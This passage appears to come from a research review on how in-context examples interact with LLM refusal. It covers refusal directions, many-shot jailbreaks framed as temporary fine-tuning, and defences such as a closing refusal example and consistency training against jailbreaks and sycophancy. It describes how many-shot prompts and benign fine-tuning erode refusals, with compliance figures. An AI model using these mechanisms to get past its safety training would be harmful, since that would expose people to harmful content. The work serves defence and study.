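In another experiment, Dai and Patel began every demonstrated answer with the same phrase, such as "Answer:", and checked whether the models copied it. Llama copied it in 86.9% of its refusals, so it had evidently learned something from the demonstrations even when it refused to do what they showed. In these cases, in-context learning worked normally and the refusal still blocked the harmful content.

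Gemma behaved differently, copying a more agreeable opening phrase in 52.1% of its compliant answers but in only 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel infer that refusal in Gemma overrides what the model has learned from its prompt, and may determine whether the model attends to the demonstrations at all.

The evidence for this stronger claim is weak. If Gemma almost always opens a refusal with the same stock words, it may begin with those words instead of the demonstrated phrase even if attention heads have retrieved the phrase. Examining the heads that attend to the phrase just before a refusal could settle the question.

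### Recognizing harm and refusing

Research on what produces a refusal inside the model started in 2024, when Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream controlled refusal, as *Minionese* (2026) recounts. This direction was the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

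Later work complicated this account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that cosine similarities between them were typically only 0.4 to 0.6, although steering along them had similar effects. The paper attributes this to a core of shared features, plus others specific to each kind of refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the text of the reasoning also helps determine whether the model refuses.

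Zhao and colleagues (2025) distinguished a model's refusal of a request from its recognition that the request is harmful. They found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's request and a refusal direction a few tokens later, just before the answer. A model could therefore still represent a request as harmful when a prompt had suppressed its refusal. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) supports this for whole conversations designed to weaken refusals. Harmful and harmless content generally remained easier to separate along harmfulness directions than along refusal directions.

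*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places trained refusal mainly in MLPs and middle layers. If this is right, refusal depends at least partly on different components from the attention heads that retrieve examples. Safety training could then still restrain in-context learning, as long as the refusal signal remains strong enough when the model begins its answer.

### Whether harmful examples act like fine-tuning

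Safety researchers have also applied the idea that a prompt acts like a change of weights. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, argue that harmful examples in a prompt amount to temporary fine-tuning on those examples, and they offer a measurement and a derivation in support.

They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B the same harmful request after increasing numbers of harmful examples. They recorded each model's internal state at the last token and plotted it in two dimensions chosen to capture most of the variation among ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. As the number of examples rose from 1 to 16, the state moved steadily from the region of harmful prompts to that of harmless prompts.

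The derivation starts from the exact weight change that Dherin and colleagues found for a single query, which does not in itself show any resemblance to training. Chen and colleagues then define Z*, the activation "with the prompt", as

Z*(x; θ) = Z(x; θ − (η/N) Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the training loss on example i. The right-hand side is the activation after a step of fine-tuning. The definition therefore assumes the equivalence that the derivation is supposed to prove. The rest of the calculation shows correctly how a small step of training would move the activations, but not that a prompt moves them in the same way.

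We can test the analogy against real fine-tuning. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 138 versions of eight chat models, each fine-tuned on harmless data. Still, LoRA training on 1,600 examples of ordinary instructions or code raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmful requests from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%. Compliance stayed below 2% after training on mathematics or medical questions.

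In the same model, Dai and Patel found that benign demonstrations in the prompt lowered harmful compliance. If examples in a prompt worked like fine-tuning, benign examples should have pushed the model in the same direction whether they appeared in the prompt or in the training data. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different examples, training used far more of them, and Dai and Patel's prompts also contained harmful demonstrations. The analogy fits OLMo better after supervised fine-tuning, where benign demonstrations raised compliance, but it fails as a general rule.

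The internal evidence supports the analogy more but is less specific. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied the same probes to its fine-tuned versions. They measured separation as the distance between the two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of the scores.

At the last token of the request, the fine-tuned models kept 97 to 113% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, even when they complied with most harmful ones. Just before the answer, harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side, and the models with clearly weakened refusal kept a median of only 38% of the separation, compared with 87% for the rest. Models whose compliance had risen more kept less separation at this point (rank correlation −0.87).

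Some of this change happens in any fine-tuning. A probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also lost separation just before the answer, keeping a median of 58% of its separation in the models with weakened refusal and 72% in the others. But the harmfulness probe's loss of separation followed the loss of refusal much more closely. Fine-tuning had therefore preserved the distinction between harmful and harmless requests but changed how the model used it. This fits other evidence that fine-tuning often changes existing abilities only superficially.

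This suggests another reading of the drift that Chen and colleagues measured. They looked only at the last token, where a change may mean that the model is less ready to refuse, even if it still recognizes the request as harmful. Prompted and fine-tuned models seem to resemble each other here, but as with simpler tasks, similar final states are weak evidence that the models reached them in the same way.

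Training on harmful data may also change a model more than training on harmless data. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning lowered the probability of a refusal's opening words from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models. It also turned the directions related to harmfulness by an average of 54 degrees. A good test of the analogy would use the same harmful examples in a prompt and in training, then check whether both turn these directions in the same way, beyond the ordinary drift of fine-tuning.

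### One refusal at the end of the prompt

Chen and colleagues used their theory to design a defense. If harmful examples act like harmful training steps, an example of a refusal should act like a step in the opposite direction. The defense therefore adds one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's request.

On one benchmark, this lowered the rate of harmful answers in Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5% to 4.2%. The position of the safety example was crucial:

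| Position of the safety example | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| At the start | 58.0% |
| In the middle | 42.5% |
| At the end | 4.2% |

These differences are hard to explain by canceling training steps. Gradient descent on a batch ignores the order of the examples, and even when a model trains on one example at a time, the theory gives no clear reason for such a large gap. A simpler explanation is that recent examples have a stronger influence, which Dai and Patel also found.

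Attention heads cannot read later positions, so a safety example placed after the harmful request can change only later states, such as the one where the answer begins. This is another problem for Chen and colleagues' explanation, which describes the example as correcting the model's state at the request.

The defense can work whether or not the theory is right. On one test, it raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests only from 9.0% to 9.2%, so the model was not just repeating the refusal at the end of its prompt. Presumably the model still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, as Cao and colleagues found in fine-tuned models, and the closing example restored the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it.

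The defended models' rates also stayed low as the number of harmful examples grew from 32 to 256. With b = 1, this increase would raise a rate of 4.2% to about 25%, so the defense seems to do more than lower the starting tendency. However, undefended Llama's compliance peaked at 64 examples, so its response to longer prompts did not follow the simple formula either. The exact figures may also be unreliable, since the paper gives undefended Qwen's rate with 32 examples as 39.5% in one place and 22.0% in another.

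### Training on prompts full of bad examples

Developers can also change the model itself. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on conversations in which a series of bad examples ends with a proper answer. The roughly 4,000 training examples also included ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles that require learning from examples.

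They then measured the probability the model assigned to a harmful answer as the number of bad examples grew. After fine-tuning, this probability no longer rose on three of four test sets, and it rose more slowly than before on the fourth. On a test of insulting behavior with 48 bad examples in the prompt, judge models rated 3 to 4% of the original model's answers appropriate, compared with 97 to 100% of the fine-tuned model's.

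This training reduced b in the formula, which contradicts the earlier result of Anil and colleagues. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the variety of formats in their training data, and the defense did not generalize without that variety. But they tested only one model, on prompts of up to about 8,000 tokens, so it is unclear whether the flat trend would continue in much longer prompts.

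Fine-tuning reduced the effect of harmful examples, and the model still did as well as before on a separate task that it could solve only by learning from examples. Anil and colleagues had worried that a defense might damage useful in-context learning if it depends on the same circuits as learning from harmful examples. The two kinds of learning might use different heads, or they might share heads and differ only in whether a refusal follows. The experiment measured only behavior, so we can't tell from it which is true.

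Answers in ordinary use became slightly worse. In long, harmless conversations, judge models rated both versions' answers as appropriate, but rated the original model's higher in side-by-side comparisons.

### Teaching a model to ignore part of its prompt

Consistency training takes a more general approach. It starts with a pair of prompts, a clean one and one with added text that should not change the answer. The model then trains to respond to the altered prompt as it would to the clean one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. One trains the model to reproduce its own answer to the clean prompt. The other matches internal states by minimizing the average of

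‖h_θ(altered prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

over the layers and the tokens at the end that both prompts share. Here h₀ is the state in the original model and h_θ the state in the model during training.

Before training on internal states, the researchers used patching to test whether those states affected the model's answers. In Gemma 2 2B, they copied the states from a neutral question into a run where the user suggested a wrong answer. The model then avoided following the suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching and 65% when only one layer's states were copied. Training on internal states and training on answers reduced flattery about equally, but training on answers worked better against prompts designed to defeat refusals.

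In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied this approach directly to in-context learning. Their altered prompts contained biographical facts like those that had led models to identify as Hitler. They trained Gemma 3 27B on 200 such prompts, all about Hitler, mixed with 200 ordinary examples, then tested it on Hitler and 43 new personas. After training on answers, the model never adopted a persona from prompts with up to 32 facts, so the resistance it learned from the Hitler prompts extended to other people.

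This could mean that additional facts no longer have an effect, but we would also expect a rate of zero if the starting tendency were very low. With a = −12 and b = 1, the model would adopt a persona only about 0.02% of the time after 32 facts, and a test of this kind would probably miss it. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to measure the small probabilities directly or use many more facts.

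Gautam and colleagues also tried matching the activations inside the MLPs. This too eliminated persona adoption, even though it trained only the attention matrices and not the MLP weights. It therefore worked by changing what attention passes to the MLPs. But it made the model's answers less aligned when the facts described harmless people. The choice of what to keep consistent seems to matter a great deal, since matching the attention weights gave only partial protection and the method of Irpan and colleagues for matching internal states gave inconsistent results.

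Training on answers also reduced traits that return when a prompt repeats the instruction used in training. In three models that had undergone inoculation, it reduced misalignment under that instruction to nearly zero. Training on answers can therefore remove much of a prompt's influence over both trained-in traits and personas that the model picks up from the prompt alone.

Consistency training can only teach a model to behave as it already does on the clean prompt. If that behavior is bad, the training may reinforce it. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model becomes more consistent by getting worse on prompts it used to handle well. The paper's method avoids this by moving only the less reliable answers toward the more reliable ones.

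The usual way of training on answers can also damage other abilities. It fixes the target answers in advance, so the model trains on text it might no longer write itself. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model answer the altered prompt during training and used a frozen copy, given the clean prompt, to score each token. This reduced flattery from 15.4% to 8.1%, while the usual method reduced it to 11.2%. It also largely avoided the usual method's losses on general tests, which reached 28 points on a mathematics test. For refusals, though, they trained on reworded requests rather than prompts full of examples, so their results don't show how well the method limits in-context learning.

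Some evidence suggests that consistency training preserves a model's existing refusal machinery. Wolf and Kudriashov (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, studied prompts in which ordinary text is split into unusual tokens, which can suppress the refusal signal in the residual stream. After consistency training, the signal survived in the same subspace as before. If this also holds for harmful examples, consistency training would protect the refusal signal that safety training created, and the model could keep the heads it uses to learn from its prompt.
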